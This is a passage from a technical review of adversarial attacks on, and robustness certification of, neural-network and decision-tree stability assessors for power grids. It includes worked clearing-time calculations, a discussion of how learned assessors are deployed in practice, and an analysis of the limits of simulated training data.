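The label is safe while this share stays above one half. With pB as the share of the runner-up label, the general formula for the safe radius is

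R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)]

If the noise is 0.1 p.u. and the model labels 90 percent of the noisy copies unstable and 10 percent stable, the certified radius is 0.05 × 2.56 = 0.128, because Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. The change this allows in each reading depends on how many readings the attacker alters. Spread evenly across all 3,900 readings in Song and colleagues' voltage-stability data, it is 0.128/√3,900, or about 0.002 p.u. per reading, a fifth of the 1 percent error that the PMU standard permits in steady conditions. If the attacker controls only one bus, with 100 readings, the same radius covers a change of nearly 0.013 p.u. in each.

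The radius grows as more of the copies receive the same label, but it has a limit. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, they establish only that pA is at least 0.9993, at 99.9 percent confidence. The radius is then 0.32, or 0.005 p.u. per reading. Doubling the noise to 0.2 p.u. would double the radius and cover about 0.01 p.u. per reading, provided the copies still agreed. They might, since Song and colleagues' network withstood random changes of almost that size. But the network would have to classify 10,000 copies before the controls must act, and noise of 0.2 p.u. could hide the difference between cases close to the stability boundary.

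Su and Zhao object that a guarantee from sampling is never completely certain. Developers can make the remaining doubt as small as they like by taking more samples. In practice, the more serious drawback is that the certified radius is small for inputs with thousands of readings.

### Calculating bounds through the network

Bound propagation calculates limits on what the network can output, instead of sampling. Su and Zhao define a score f that is positive as long as the original label holds. They then use a program named α,β-CROWN to try to prove that f stays positive for every input within the allowed range.

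The difficulty comes from the network's non-linear parts. In Su and Zhao's network these are ReLUs, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The program first calculates the lowest and highest value, l and u, that can reach each ReLU. If both have the same sign, the ReLU behaves as a straight line and poses no problem. If l is negative and u positive, the program encloses the ReLU between two lines:

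αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1

It then works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with whichever line gives the lower result, until only the inputs remain. This produces a linear lower bound, f(x) ≥ a·x + c. If each input can move by up to ε from its reported value x0, the lowest value of the bound is

a·x0 + c − ε Σ|ai|

When this number is positive, no permitted change can flip the label. The last term is the same sum that gave the largest possible shift in the linear example, so for a linear model the certificate's bound on the shift exactly equals the shift the strongest attack produces.

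For a neural network, the straight lines can make the bound too pessimistic. Consider one input x between −1 and 1 and the score

f(x) = 0.1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.2)

The score never falls below 0.1, so the label is safe. The program replaces the first ReLU with αx and the second with 0.4(x + 1), which gives f(x) ≥ (α − 0.4)x − 0.3. With α = 0, the bound can fall to −0.7, which is too low to prove the label safe. The α-CROWN stage searches for a better slope and finds α = 0.4, which raises the bound to −0.3, but this is still negative.

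The β-CROWN stage splits the problem at a ReLU's bend. For negative x, both ReLUs output zero and the score is exactly 0.1. For positive x, the first ReLU outputs x and the second outputs at most 0.8x, so the score is at least 0.1 + 0.2x. The score is positive in both cases, which completes the proof. In a large network, each split can lead to more splits, and the program uses extra variables, the β in its name, to carry these conditions through the calculation efficiently.

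### Certification on a 500-bus grid

Su and Zhao applied the program to pre-fault assessment of transient stability on their model of the South Carolina grid, which has 60 power sources and 206 loads. Their classifier was 99.15 percent accurate. For each of 1,000 operating points, they first tried a projected gradient descent attack, which takes about 0.008 seconds, and tried certification only if the attack failed. At the 5 percent limit described earlier, the attack flipped 63.4 percent of the predictions. The α stage certified 29.7 percent and the β stage another 6.5 percent, leaving 0.4 percent undecided.

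Certification therefore settled almost every case that the attack could not. It took about half a second on average, which is fast enough for preventive control but would take up much of the time available after a fault. It can also locate the limit for a single operating point. In one example, the program certified changes of up to 6 percent, while the attack succeeded at 7 percent.

Su and Zhao then used certification to choose a safer operating plan. Their optimisation program finds the cheapest way to run the grid while keeping the predicted transient stability index above a minimum. If the resulting plan fails certification, the program raises the minimum and tries again. They allowed the same changes as in the random test described earlier, such as 20 percent in wind and solar output. The cheapest plan had a predicted index of 61.3 and failed. After seven rounds, the program found a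 plan that passed, with an index of 63.3. This plan moved 25.5 megawatts of production from one generator to another, which raised the cost from $19,035.60 to $19,057.80, or by about 0.1 percent.

This approach leaves the neural network unchanged and moves the grid to a state where the network's prediction is dependable. Operators can do this only before a fault. The low cost also comes from a single example, and would be higher where cheap generators are already at their limits. With the minimum index set to 67.5, the program found no workable plan.

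### Certifying decision trees

Decision trees are easier to certify because they divide the possible inputs into boxes. Suppose a tree labels a case unstable when the voltage is below 0.85 p.u. at one bus and below 0.90 p.u. at another. A case with readings of 0.80 and 0.86 p.u. is 0.05 from the first threshold and 0.04 from the second, so changing each reading by less than 0.04 p.u. cannot flip the label. For a single tree, a computer can check every box and find the smallest change that would flip the label. Forests are harder to certify because the number of overlapping boxes grows quickly with the number of trees.

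The physically constrained attack in *Cybersecurity Analysis of Data-Driven Power System Stability Assessment* uses nonlinear optimisation to search for adversarial examples. Finding one proves that a tree is vulnerable, but failing to find one certifies that the tree is safe only if the search was exhaustive, which nonlinear optimisation does not usually guarantee.

### What a certificate proves

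A certificate proves only that the label does not change within the stated bound, so a wrong label can also be certified. A model that labels every case "stable" would pass certification at any bound and miss every instability. If Su and Zhao's classifier mislabels an unstable operating point as stable, certification can show only that it would make the same mistake throughout the surrounding range.

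A certificate alone cannot establish that the network's label is correct, so checking the label takes a separate simulation. Su and Zhao simulated many random variations of their certified plan and found all of them stable. They present this as evidence that the certification method is complete, meaning that it can always determine whether the label changes, but it is better evidence that the network labeled this plan correctly.

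A certificate also covers only the range of changes it was computed for. One for changes of up to 0.01 p.u. does not protect against an attacker who scales every voltage up by 15 percent or blocks the data altogether. If the range includes combinations that no real grid could produce, the method may refuse to certify a case because of one of them. For example, if a model adds the outputs of two generators that can each vary by 5 megawatts, a method that treats them as independent must allow for a change of 10 megawatts in the total. But if total production must stay the same, any increase in one generator's output is offset by a decrease in the other's, and the total does not change.

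Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Certification of Neural Networks for Power System Transient Stability Assessment*, account for both the grid's physical limits and the correctness of the model's label. Their method calculates a lower and an upper bound on a model's robustness. For the lower bound, it builds the grid's physical constraints into the certification, so that physically impossible inputs do not count against the model. For the upper bound, it searches for inputs that flip the model's label, checks whether the grid is actually stable in those states, and counts a flip as an error only if the new label is false. If, for example, certification proves the model robust in 60 of 100 cases and the search finds confirmed errors in 25, the model is robust in between 60 and 75 percent of cases.

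The same check would show how many of the flips in Su and Zhao's tests were errors. Lu and colleagues tested their method on the ten-machine New England system and on a real regional grid. They also used it to choose between networks with similar accuracy on clean data, and retrained the networks on the errors it found.

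## Whether a false "stable" verdict would delay emergency control

The warnings about blackouts assume that a false-stable verdict can keep emergency control off until the generators separate. For the verdict to cause the separation, four things must be true:

1. The model's verdict triggers the emergency control.
2. The verdict stays wrong until it is too late to act.
3. Nothing else acts in time.
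4. Late action fails where prompt action would have worked.

Physics strongly supports the claim that late action fails. There is much less evidence that any grid lets a learned verdict trigger emergency control.

### How quickly the chance to act runs out

The single machine from the first section has a critical clearing time of 0.164 seconds. Suppose that the breakers clear the fault after 0.18 seconds instead. The rotor angle at that moment is

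δc = δ0 + Pm t²/(2M) = 0.524 + 0.18²/0.0531 = 1.134 radians, or 65 degrees

The rotor has gained 0.611 units of energy, but the grid can absorb at most 0.475 before the angle reaches the unstable equilibrium at 138 degrees. The rotor passes that point about 0.28 seconds after clearing and keeps going.

Emergency control can still save the machine by cutting its mechanical power. Suppose it cuts the power from 1.0 to 0.7 p.u., for example by disconnecting three of ten identical units at a power station. The unstable equilibrium then moves out to 152.2 degrees, or 2.656 radians, where 1.5 sin δ = 0.7. If the cut comes at an angle δa, the rotor swings back only if its remaining energy is no more than the grid can absorb between δa and 152.2 degrees:

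(δa − δ0) + 1.5(cos δa − cos δc) ≤ 1.5(cos δa − cos 152.2°) − 0.7(2.656 − δa)

The terms in cos δa cancel, which leaves 0.3 δa ≤ 0.625. The cut must therefore come before the rotor passes 2.08 radians, or about 119 degrees. At that angle both sides of the inequality equal 0.190, which confirms the result. Adding up the rotor's travel time to that angle gives a deadline of 0.18 seconds after the fault is cleared.

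The rotor takes 0.46 seconds to get 180 degrees ahead of the grid, when the loss of synchronism would be plain to see. This remedy would have stopped working more than a quarter of a second earlier.

A model that needs 100 milliseconds of post-fault data produces its first verdict when the rotor is at 99 degrees. That leaves about 80 milliseconds to decide, send a signal and disconnect the units. If signalling and breaker operation take 50 milliseconds, the units disconnect when the rotor is at 112 degrees, and the rotor peaks at about 138 degrees before swinging back.

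The deadline depends heavily on how long the fault lasted. The table repeats the calculation for four faults, with the same cut to 0.7 p.u.

| Fault cleared after | Deadline for the cut, after clearing | Time left after a 100 ms window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 s | 0.36 s | 0.26 s |
| 0.18 s | 0.18 s | 0.08 s |
| 0.19 s | 0.09 s | None |
| 0.20 s | 0.02 s | None |

With this remedy and this window, a false-stable verdict can change the outcome only for faults lasting between 0.164 and about 0.188 seconds. The machine survives shorter faults without help, and for longer ones even a correct verdict comes too late. A larger cut widens the range. Halving the mechanical power extends the deadline for the 0.20-second fault from 0.02 to 0.10 seconds, but loses more generation. The faults for which the verdict matters most therefore lie close to the grid's stability boundary, where small changes to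 the measurements can most easily flip a model's verdict. A study that counts flipped verdicts across all its test faults does not show how many fall in this range.

The calculation leaves out damping and voltage regulators and treats the cut as instantaneous. It also assumes that tripping units changes neither the machine's inertia nor the network. Disconnecting three of ten units actually removes 30 percent of the inertia, so the remaining units have less energy to lose, which extends the deadline to 128 degrees, or 0.22 seconds. But disconnecting units also raises the reactance between the power station and the grid, which lowers the peak electrical power and makes the deadline earlier again. The 0.18-second figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and a grid with many machines needs a full simulation.

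The length of the measurement window also matters in real designs. In *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, the IEEE's committee on protective relays (PSRC) tested a learned predictor of rotor-angle stability on the 39-bus system, with one sample per cycle. Four samples of generator voltage, which take about 67 milliseconds, were enough for more than 98 percent accuracy, while generator speeds needed twelve samples, or 200 milliseconds, for a comparable result. In the 0.18-second example, the voltage-based predictor would leave more than 100 milliseconds for action, and the speed-based one would miss the deadline even if its verdict were correct.

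Song and colleagues use a full second of data, by which time the machine in the example would already have slipped. Their window suits short-term voltage stability, because voltage instability can take several seconds to develop. They warn that a missed instability could delay fault isolation, but their model's input begins after the breakers have isolated the fault. Their conference paper, *Understanding Credibility of Adversarial Examples* (2021), refers more generally to a hard deadline for "restorative actions". A false verdict could still delay shedding load to help voltages recover.

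### What learned assessors do in working grids

Some control rooms use learned assessors, but the documented ones appear to advise operators. *Practical implementation and Operational Experience of Machine Learning Surrogate Model* (Giannuzzi, 2026) describes one at Terna, Italy's transmission operator. It combines a deep neural network with XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, and has three real-time applications in the national control room. The paper's keywords include "Awareness System", which suggests that the assessor informs operators and does not trip equipment.

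Terna's assessor classifies the grid's present state, so a false "stable" verdict could deprive operators of a warning before a fault but would not delay an automatic response after one. Operators could still simulate a doubtful case, but Giannuzzi presents the assessor as a way to avoid the computational burden of simulations, so that check may not always be available.

Oliveira, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Special Report for SC C2 Power System Operation and Control*, review papers for the 2026 meeting of CIGRE, an international association of power-grid engineers. They describe AI chiefly as decision support for operators and ask, among other questions for discussion, how far it can go in grid operation and where people should stay involved. A system in Japan's Nagano region has produced operational results using neural networks and random forests to recommend settings for voltage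 equipment, a slower task than stopping generators from separating. Giannuzzi also helped to write this review, so the two sources are not fully independent.

The French grid operator RTE wants machine learning to help run its network safely and autonomously, according to Zhang and colleagues. But for real-time transient stability, the RTE work in the CIGRE review tests a physical method, an extended form of the equal-area criterion, against RTE's reference simulator. Neither Giannuzzi's summary nor the CIGRE review's account of AI tools mentions a learned assessor that disconnects generators or customers on its own.

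At least one grid operator is willing to let software act on wide-area PMU measurements. NASPI (2025), a North American forum on PMU technology, reports that Terna's control centre has a controller that reads PMU data and generates commands to damp a slow oscillation between northern and southern Italy, which lasted more than ten minutes in December 2017. The description does not mention machine learning, and damping an oscillation is a different task from stopping a first-swing separation.

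A voltage dip would activate IEEE PSRC's proposed predictor, and a prediction of instability could then trigger generator or load shedding without operator involvement. The committee's evidence comes from simulations, including a study of the Venezuelan grid, and the committee recommends introducing data-driven protection gradually. Aygul and colleagues present their attack tests as a way to validate autonomous predictors before deployment. The warning about delayed emergency control therefore concerns a design that engineers are considering, and as of 2026 no operator is known to use it.

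### How long the verdict has to stay wrong

Many attack studies treat the model's verdict as final, but a working assessor could issue a new one whenever fresh measurements arrive. Yu, Hill and colleagues (2016) built such a system in *Intelligent Time-Adaptive Transient Stability Assessment System*, using a long short-term memory network, a recurrent network that carries information from one time step to the next. The network updates its estimate at each step. The system gives a verdict if the estimate clearly indicates stability or instability, and otherwise waits for more data.

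Repeated assessment helps most when the rotor moves slowly towards the point of no return. In the example, suppose again that signalling and breakers take 50 milliseconds and PMUs report 60 times a second. After a 0.17-second fault, the assessor could follow its first verdict with 12 more in time to save the machine. After a 0.18-second fault, it could add only one, so an attacker would have to mislead the model for only about 30 milliseconds beyond the first verdict.

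Successive verdicts also rely on overlapping data. A 100-millisecond window holds six reports at this rate, and moving it forward by one report keeps five of them. If those five are false, most of the data behind the next verdict is false. An attacker can also recalculate the disturbance as new measurements arrive. Liu and colleagues do this in five stages within a single window in their attack on a transient stability model. A precomputed universal perturbation is less flexible, because moving the window changes which part of the perturbation is added to each model input.

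If the system waits when it is unsure, an attacker can also delay emergency control by keeping the estimate in the undecided range for a few more reports, which probably requires a smaller change to the input than forcing a "stable" verdict. Engineers could set a deadline after which the system treats an undecided case as unstable, but the attacker could then use the same small change to trigger emergency control unnecessarily. If the system stops at its first clear verdict, later measurements cannot correct a confident but false "stable" verdict. Continuing to assess after a "stable" verdict would remove that problem with little downside.

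### What else could save the generators

Many grids already have automatic schemes, called special protection systems or system integrity protection schemes, for disturbances that would make generators separate. Most are event-based, according to IEEE PSRC, meaning that status signals reporting a listed outage start a predetermined response. Like the response tables in the first section, these schemes cover only disturbances that engineers have foreseen.

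An event-based scheme does not have to wait for a window of post-fault measurements. If it cut the power within 50 milliseconds of clearing, it would save the machine after the 0.19-second fault in the table. An assessor with a 100-millisecond window is too slow for that fault. Changes to voltage readings would not affect the event-based scheme, but an intruder who could forge the status signals might block it.

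Some protection is built into the power station. Mozina's tutorial for relay engineers lists fast valving, high-speed excitation and independent-pole breakers alongside generator tripping. Fast valving closes steam valves to reduce the turbine's power. High-speed excitation strengthens the rotor's magnetic field, which raises the peak electrical power. In the example, raising that peak from 1.50 to 1.62 p.u. as the fault clears would keep the machine in synchronism after the 0.18-second fault without any verdict from a model. Independent-pole breakers open each of the three phases separately, so if only one phase sticks, the remaining fault is milder than if all three had stuck.

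These measures can prevent loss of synchronism. Out-of-step relays act later and separate a machine from the grid once it has fallen out of step, as IEEE PSRC explains in a report on generator protection. The committee says it is never desirable to trip a generator during a stable swing, in which the angle rises and then returns, so the relays need clear evidence before they act. If the relay in the example waited for 180 degrees, it would operate 0.46 seconds after clearing. That would be far too late to keep the machine in synchronism, but it could still protect the machine and the rest of the grid.

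Standards also favour waiting over tripping too early. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, has a standard on relay performance during power swings. The standard's purpose, according to NERC's *Consideration of Comments*, is to ensure that load-responsive relays do not trip during stable swings when there is no fault. These relays use local measurements, so an attacker who alters only the data sent to the control centre does not affect their inputs. IEEE PSRC notes that relying on local measurements also limits their view of wide-area disturbances.

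If the disturbance spreads, operators can limit the damage by splitting the grid. The CIGRE review describes a scheme that opens predetermined breakers to separate Mumbai from the surrounding grid, then balances generation and demand inside the island. Under-frequency load shedding disconnects customers when generation falls short and the frequency drops. Neither measure brings a slipping generator back into step. Engineers who use load shedding to prevent separation must choose the location carefully, because cutting demand near an accelerating generator removes some of the load that holds it back.

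A false "stable" verdict can lead to the loss of a generator without causing a blackout. Operators normally keep enough margin to withstand losing one generator, but that margin may be too small because the fault has already taken a line out of service and a whole group of generators can separate from the rest of the grid together.

Backup protection can also fail. IEEE PSRC's *Power Swing and Out-of-Step Considerations on Transmission Lines* (2005) calls power swing protection one of the more difficult and commonly misunderstood issues that engineers examined after the August 2003 North American blackout. In the CIGRE review, an analysis of Chile's February 2025 blackout found that the grid behaved differently from one that fully met the mandatory requirements.

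### Whether the assessor adds to other protection or replaces it

The harm from a false "stable" verdict depends on how engineers connect the assessor to the rest of the protection. Suppose a grid with an event-based scheme adds an assessor, and either can start emergency control. A false "stable" verdict then leaves the grid no worse off than it was without the assessor, because the event-based scheme still covers the outages on its list and nothing covered the others before.

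If emergency control starts only when both the deep-learning assessor and the event-based scheme trigger it, a false "stable" verdict can block a response that the event-based scheme would have started alone. Engineers might choose this arrangement to avoid disconnecting customers unnecessarily. A false "stable" verdict can also prevent the response if the assessor replaces the event-based scheme.

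Learned assessors, which are built partly to cut costs, could realistically replace event-based schemes. IEEE PSRC describes event-based schemes as complex, cumbersome and costly because they need many communication links to report every important outage, and it sees potential for simpler schemes that use PMU data and machine learning. An operator that switched to save money would lose the protection that does not depend on the model. That loss would matter even without an attacker, because the learned predictor in the committee's own test raised no false alarms but missed about 3 in every 100 unstable cases.

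Letting either system act protects best against a missed instability, but it is also the arrangement most exposed to false alarms, because any false-unstable verdict can start emergency control. Liu and colleagues' attack produced this kind of error.

### Which way the attacks flip predictions

Only a false-stable verdict can delay emergency control. The table shows whether the errors in the attack studies covered earlier were false-stable or false-unstable, where reported.

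| Study | Property assessed | Direction of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Aygul and colleagues | Transient stability | Unstable to stable, from uniform scaling |
| Liu and colleagues | Transient stability | Stable to unstable in every successful case |
| *Adversarial Attack for Deep Learning Model in Power System Transient Stability Analysis* | Transient stability | None given in the abstract |
| *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* | Transient stability | None given in the abstract |
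| Kesici and colleagues | Transient stability | Overall fall in performance only |
| Ren and Xu | Transient stability | Overall fall in accuracy only |
| Attack on predicted clearing times, in Zhang and colleagues' review | Transient stability | Overestimates, which have the same effect as false-stable verdicts |
| Su and Zhao | Transient stability, before a fault | Total share of changed labels only |
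| Song and colleagues, fast gradient sign | Short-term voltage stability | Both |
| Song and colleagues, universal | Short-term voltage stability | Unclear, possibly one label for every case |
| Ren and colleagues | Short-term voltage stability | Both, unless more than nine-tenths of cases were in one class |

For transient stability after a fault, the clearest evidence of missed instabilities therefore comes from uniform scaling, not small perturbations. The gradient-based methods that made Song and colleagues' voltage model miss an instability could quite possibly do the same to a rotor-angle model, since they don't favour either type of error. The published figures do not yet establish how often this would happen. Researchers already have the labels, so they could find out with almost no extra work by counting false "stable" and false "unstable" verdicts separately.

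### What a closed-loop test would need

None of the studies in the table appears to have followed a false-stable verdict through a missed control action to a simulated collapse. Liu and colleagues come close in their mathematical statement of the attacker's problem, which requires the attack to change the state of the grid by at least a set amount through the action of the data-driven algorithm. In their experiment, they confirmed that the grid stayed stable in one case but otherwise measured only the change in the model's prediction, not what an unnecessary emergency response would have done.

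Earlier research went further, tracing the effects of false data through to the generators, but it studied control systems with no learned assessor. *A Taxonomy of Data Attacks in Power Systems* (2020) describes work on controls that use energy storage to keep generators stable. The attacker scales or shifts the reported rotor speed, rotor angle and accelerating power. After a major fault, the control may then fail to balance the mechanical and electrical forces on the rotor, so the generator drifts from its set point and disconnects from the grid.

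A test of the delay argument would combine the two lines of research by letting an attacked assessor control a simulated grid. The assessor would have to receive measurements with realistic PMU rates and delays. The simulation would also need the event-based schemes, out-of-step relays and load shedding that a real grid would have, along with any checks on incoming data. The CIGRE review describes one such check, which sorts PMUs into reliable, suspect, bad and unavailable before their readings reach other applications.

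Researchers would need to run each fault at least three times, once with a correct verdict, once with a false "stable" verdict, and once with no assessor. In the one-machine example with the 0.18-second fault and no other protection, the machine stays in synchronism with the correct verdict but loses it in the other two runs. The attack therefore cancels the assessor's benefit but leaves the grid no worse off than it would be without an assessor. If the assessor had replaced an event-based scheme that covered this fault, the machine would stay in synchronism in a fourth run with the old scheme, and the loss of synchronism under attack would be due to the decision to rely on the model.

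The choice of faults matters as much as the number of runs. Testing only very long faults would show no harm from false verdicts, because nothing could save the generators anyway, while testing only faults just beyond the critical clearing time would exaggerate the harm. Researchers could draw fault types and durations from operating records and report how much generation and demand was lost instead of the model's accuracy.

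The work could follow the plan NASPI describes for Terna's damping controller, which begins with simulations of the 2017 oscillation, then connects the real controller to a simulated grid, and ends with field trials. Testers could attack a stability assessor in the first two stages without risk to customers. Connecting real hardware would also show how much of the 80 milliseconds in the example remains after communication delays, and whether an attack prepared for one set of measurements still works once the controls act and change the measurements.

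## How far the results depend on simulated training data

Almost every attack result on stability assessors comes from a model trained and tested on simulated faults. Real instabilities are too rare to fill a training library, and no operator will cause them on purpose. Doing so could damage equipment and endanger people, as *Towards Robust Stability Prediction in Smart Grids* points out, and experts would still have to label the records. *A Multi-module Robust Method for Transient Stability Assessment* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which studies a different attack that plants false labels in the training data, names past operating records as a second source of cases.

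Those records contain few instabilities. *Enhancing Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Power System Event Classifiers via Transferability* (Cheng, Yu and Follum, 2025) used two years of PMU data from the Western Interconnection, the synchronised grid of the western United States. Utility logs provided 1,204 labelled samples of line events, generator events, oscillations and normal operation, with no category for loss of synchronism.

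Researchers who simulate their cases have to decide which faults to include, how many cases should be unstable and how the loads behave. Each decision could make a model look more or less fragile than it would be on a working grid.

### The balance of stable and unstable cases

The attack by Liu and colleagues flipped predictions only from stable to unstable. They attribute this to a surplus of stable training cases, which they say made the network learn mainly the features of stability.

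A simple calculation predicts the opposite. Suppose a model places each case on a scale s, with stable cases spread around −1 and unstable ones around +1, both normally distributed with standard deviation σ = 0.5. The boundary that gives the fewest errors is

s* = (σ²/2) ln(number of stable cases / number of unstable cases)

A surplus of stable cases in the training data should make instabilities easier to hide. With equal numbers of stable and unstable cases, the boundary is at zero, and a typical case of either kind is 1.0 away from it. With nine stable cases for every unstable one, the boundary moves to 0.125 × 2.20 = 0.27, which leaves the typical unstable case 0.73 away and the typical stable case 1.27 away. An attacker who can shift a case by up to 0.9 can then make the typical unstable case look stable, but could flip neither typical case when the numbers were equal.

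The results of an early study are consistent with this calculation. In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) trained a network on a 14-bus system where only 1.36 percent of the simulated operating points were safe. On the test set, the network labelled all 1,485 unsafe points correctly but mislabelled 3 of the 15 safe ones. The three adversarial examples they describe also changed the network's label from safe to unsafe, the larger class.

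Liu and colleagues' attack flipped predictions towards the smaller class, unstable cases, so something else may explain the flips. The attack adds short voltage pulses, which may look more like instability than like recovery. The network that generates the pulses also trains on observed cases, and if most of those were stable, it had few examples from which to learn to disguise unstable ones. Or the surplus of stable cases may have led the assessor to learn such a narrow range of stable behaviour that it classifies any unfamiliar trace as unstable, which is close to Liu and colleagues' own explanation. Retraining the assessor on equal numbers of stable and unstable cases and repeating the attack would help to separate these possibilities.

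Balanced training sets may therefore understate how easily an attacker could hide an instability from a model trained on the natural mix of cases, the vast majority of which are stable. Developers often give unstable cases extra weight, which can correct for this imbalance. In the calculation above, a weight of nine moves the boundary back to zero.

### Gaps in the sampling

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis tested N-1 security combined with small-signal stability, not transient stability. They checked whether the 14-bus system could withstand the loss of any one line on a list, and whether small oscillations would die out afterwards. The neural network's inputs were the planned outputs of four generators, each scaled from 0 to 1.

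Lowering all four inputs by 0.5 percent of their range changed the network's classification of one point from safe to unsafe. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis report two more such changes at 1 percent, although the original and altered inputs they print for those two points differ by 2.5 percent. Conventional calculations confirmed that the altered points were still safe, so the network was wrong each time.

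The training data help to explain why such small changes caused errors. The 10,000 operating points formed an even grid, with ten values for each of the four generators. Neighbouring values were 11 percent of the range apart, more than twenty times the smallest change that caused an error. Between those points, the network had to interpolate the boundary. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis concluded that adversarial examples can show where a model needs more detailed sampling.

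Researchers tried a related remedy on a 9-bus system, using a simpler test of N-1 security. They found 1,152 adversarial examples among the training cases, added them with their correct labels and retrained the network. Accuracy on unaltered test cases rose from 97.8 to 99.5 percent. For input changes of up to 10 percent, the share of test cases with a confirmed adversarial example fell from 2.9 to 0.9 percent. Many of the remaining changes in the network's classification were correct, because the altered input had moved the operating point across the grid's real security boundary.

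Better sampling also reduces ordinary errors in transient stability models. In *Versatile and Robust Transient Stability Assessment via Instance Transfer Learning*, Meghdadi, Tack and colleagues (2021) trained pre-fault models on two versions of a 15,000-case training set from the 39-bus system. The first varied all the loads in every case, while 5,000 cases in the second varied only the loads that most affect the area around the fault. For a fault on one line, the second version reduced the share of test cases wrongly classified as stable from 2.30 to 1.55 percent, with almost the same overall accuracy. The study did not test the models against attacks, so the result shows a better-placed boundary between stable and unstable cases but not resistance to tampering.

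Coarse sampling overstates a model's fragility if its developers could easily have simulated more cases. On a large grid, they may not be able to. Trying ten values for each of ten generators would require ten billion simulations, or more than 300 years of computation at one second each. Developers therefore have to concentrate their simulations near the stability boundary, and any gaps they leave would be real weaknesses in the finished model.

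### Attackers who train on the defender's data

*Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023), a study of black-box attacks outside the power industry, sorts tests that use a substitute model by whether the attacker and defender have the same data source, model design and class balance. The case where all three match is ideal for the attacker.

In Song and colleagues' black-box tests on short-term voltage stability, the substitute network had the same design and settings as the target and trained on the same 4,536 cases, so the two networks differed only in their random starting weights. The universal perturbations also came from 1,000 of the defender's training cases.

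An intruder who has stolen the training data would have the same advantage. Anyone else would have to simulate faults using their own guesses about loads, line data and generator controls. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026), which applies the same classification to fake images, observes that attackers rarely share the defender's data distribution. The voltage-stability tests probably overstate how well the changes would transfer for an attacker without the stolen data.

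The design of the models also affects how often an attack on one works on another. In a 2025 study, Cheng and colleagues trained five networks to identify the type of event in the western PMU data, then tested how often a change computed on one network fooled another. Changes made for ResNet-18 with the fast gradient sign method fooled the closely related ResNet-50 in 61 percent of cases, but VGG-13 in only 23 percent. The rate was below 35 percent for most other pairs, whereas rates above 60 percent are common between image networks. All five networks were trained on the same data, so these figures don't measure the effect of using a separate dataset.

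### Small test systems and large grids

Attacks did more damage on larger grids than on the 39-bus system in Liu and colleagues' tests, and to some of the models that Aygul and colleagues tested. This suggests that studies on the 39-bus system understate the models' fragility, but grid size may not be the cause. Liu and colleagues simulated 2,000 faults on every system, so the larger systems had much sparser training data. The 118-bus system, with roughly 180 lines, had about 11 faults per line, compared with about 59 on the 39-bus system, which has 34 lines. A fair comparison would increase the number of simulated faults along with the number of lines.

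Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis's results are also evidence against a simple effect of system size, since the difficulty of the task can evidently matter more than the number of buses. On a 162-bus system, they balanced the data by finding the nearest safe operating point to each unsafe one, which also placed many cases close to the boundary. In more than 99 percent of test cases, no input change of up to 1 percent could flip the network's label. When changes of up to 10 percent were allowed, 129 of the 3,000 cases had a confirmed adversarial example. This network classified N-1 security using a simplified power-flow calculation. When they used the full calculation on a 162-bus system and made the voltage settings and some loads uncertain, a new network was only 90.5 percent accurate on unaltered cases.

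Test systems also have unrealistically complete measurements. Liu and colleagues placed a PMU at every bus, while the data that Cheng and colleagues used in 2025 came from only 40 PMUs for the entire western interconnection. With so few PMUs, an attacker would have fewer sensors to alter, but the assessor would also have fewer unaltered readings to outweigh the false ones.

### What the simulator leaves out

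Raw simulator traces contain no sensor noise, so a network trained on them can rely on details that real noise would hide. This may make it more fragile than one trained on field data. But noise also helps hide an attacker's changes. To measure this effect, Cheng and colleagues used a median filter to split each PMU signal into a smooth part and a noisy remainder. The ratio between the two varied naturally with a standard deviation of 1.6 decibels, so they allowed their attacks to change it by up to 1 decibel.

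A change of 1 decibel lets the noisy part grow by about 12 percent. If the attacker's pattern is unrelated to the existing noise, it can be about half as large as that noise:

√(1.12² − 1) ≈ 0.5

Even a much smaller jagged pattern would stand out on a noise-free trace. Clean simulated data may therefore exaggerate how easily small changes fool a model, while also making those changes seem easier to notice than they would be in real measurements.

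Errors in the simulator's description of the grid can also make the training labels wrong, because the simulator supplies them. In the single-machine example from the first section, the peak electrical power after the fault is 1.50 p.u. and the critical clearing time is 0.164 seconds. If the real peak is 1.45 p.u., about 3 percent lower, the critical clearing time is 0.156 seconds. A fault lasting 0.16 seconds would then be labelled stable in the library but be unstable on the grid. The critical angle falls from 59.1 to 56.2 degrees, almost six times the half-degree false reading considered earlier.

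An assessor that reproduced the simulator perfectly would misjudge the 0.16-second fault even without an attack. Tests that take training and test labels from the same simulator cannot detect the simulator's errors, so they understate how often a deployed model would be wrong. Load models are a likely source of error. Song and colleagues used an industry-standard mixture of motors, lighting and other loads, but the real mixture changes with the weather and the time of day.

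The grid's layout changes as well. Song and colleagues' faults end with the loss of one or two lines, so their data cover many network layouts, but the training and test cases come from the same library. *Intelligent Domain Adaptation for Power System Transient Stability Assessment Under Varying Operating Scenarios* (2026) describes how transient stability models lose accuracy when operating conditions vary, and proposes adapting them by aligning the statistical patterns of old and new data. A case from unfamiliar conditions may lie closer to the model's decision boundary, or on the wrong side of it. Attack tests on familiar cases would then understate the fragility of a model that its developers have not updated.

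Few of the libraries represent a grid with many inverter-based plants, such as solar farms and batteries. These plants have no heavy rotor connected to the grid, so the grid loses inertia when they replace synchronous generators. Meghdadi and colleagues, for instance, treat renewable generation as negative load and leave converter behaviour to future work.

Halving the inertia of the machine in the example would reduce its critical clearing time by a factor of √2, to 0.116 seconds. A fault cleared after 0.1 seconds would then leave the rotor at 52 degrees instead of 41, about 7 degrees short of the critical angle instead of 18. Ordinary faults would therefore lie closer to the stability boundary, where small changes to the measurements can have a larger effect. This estimate leaves out the inverters' controls, which could widen the margin or narrow it further.

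### Evidence from working grids

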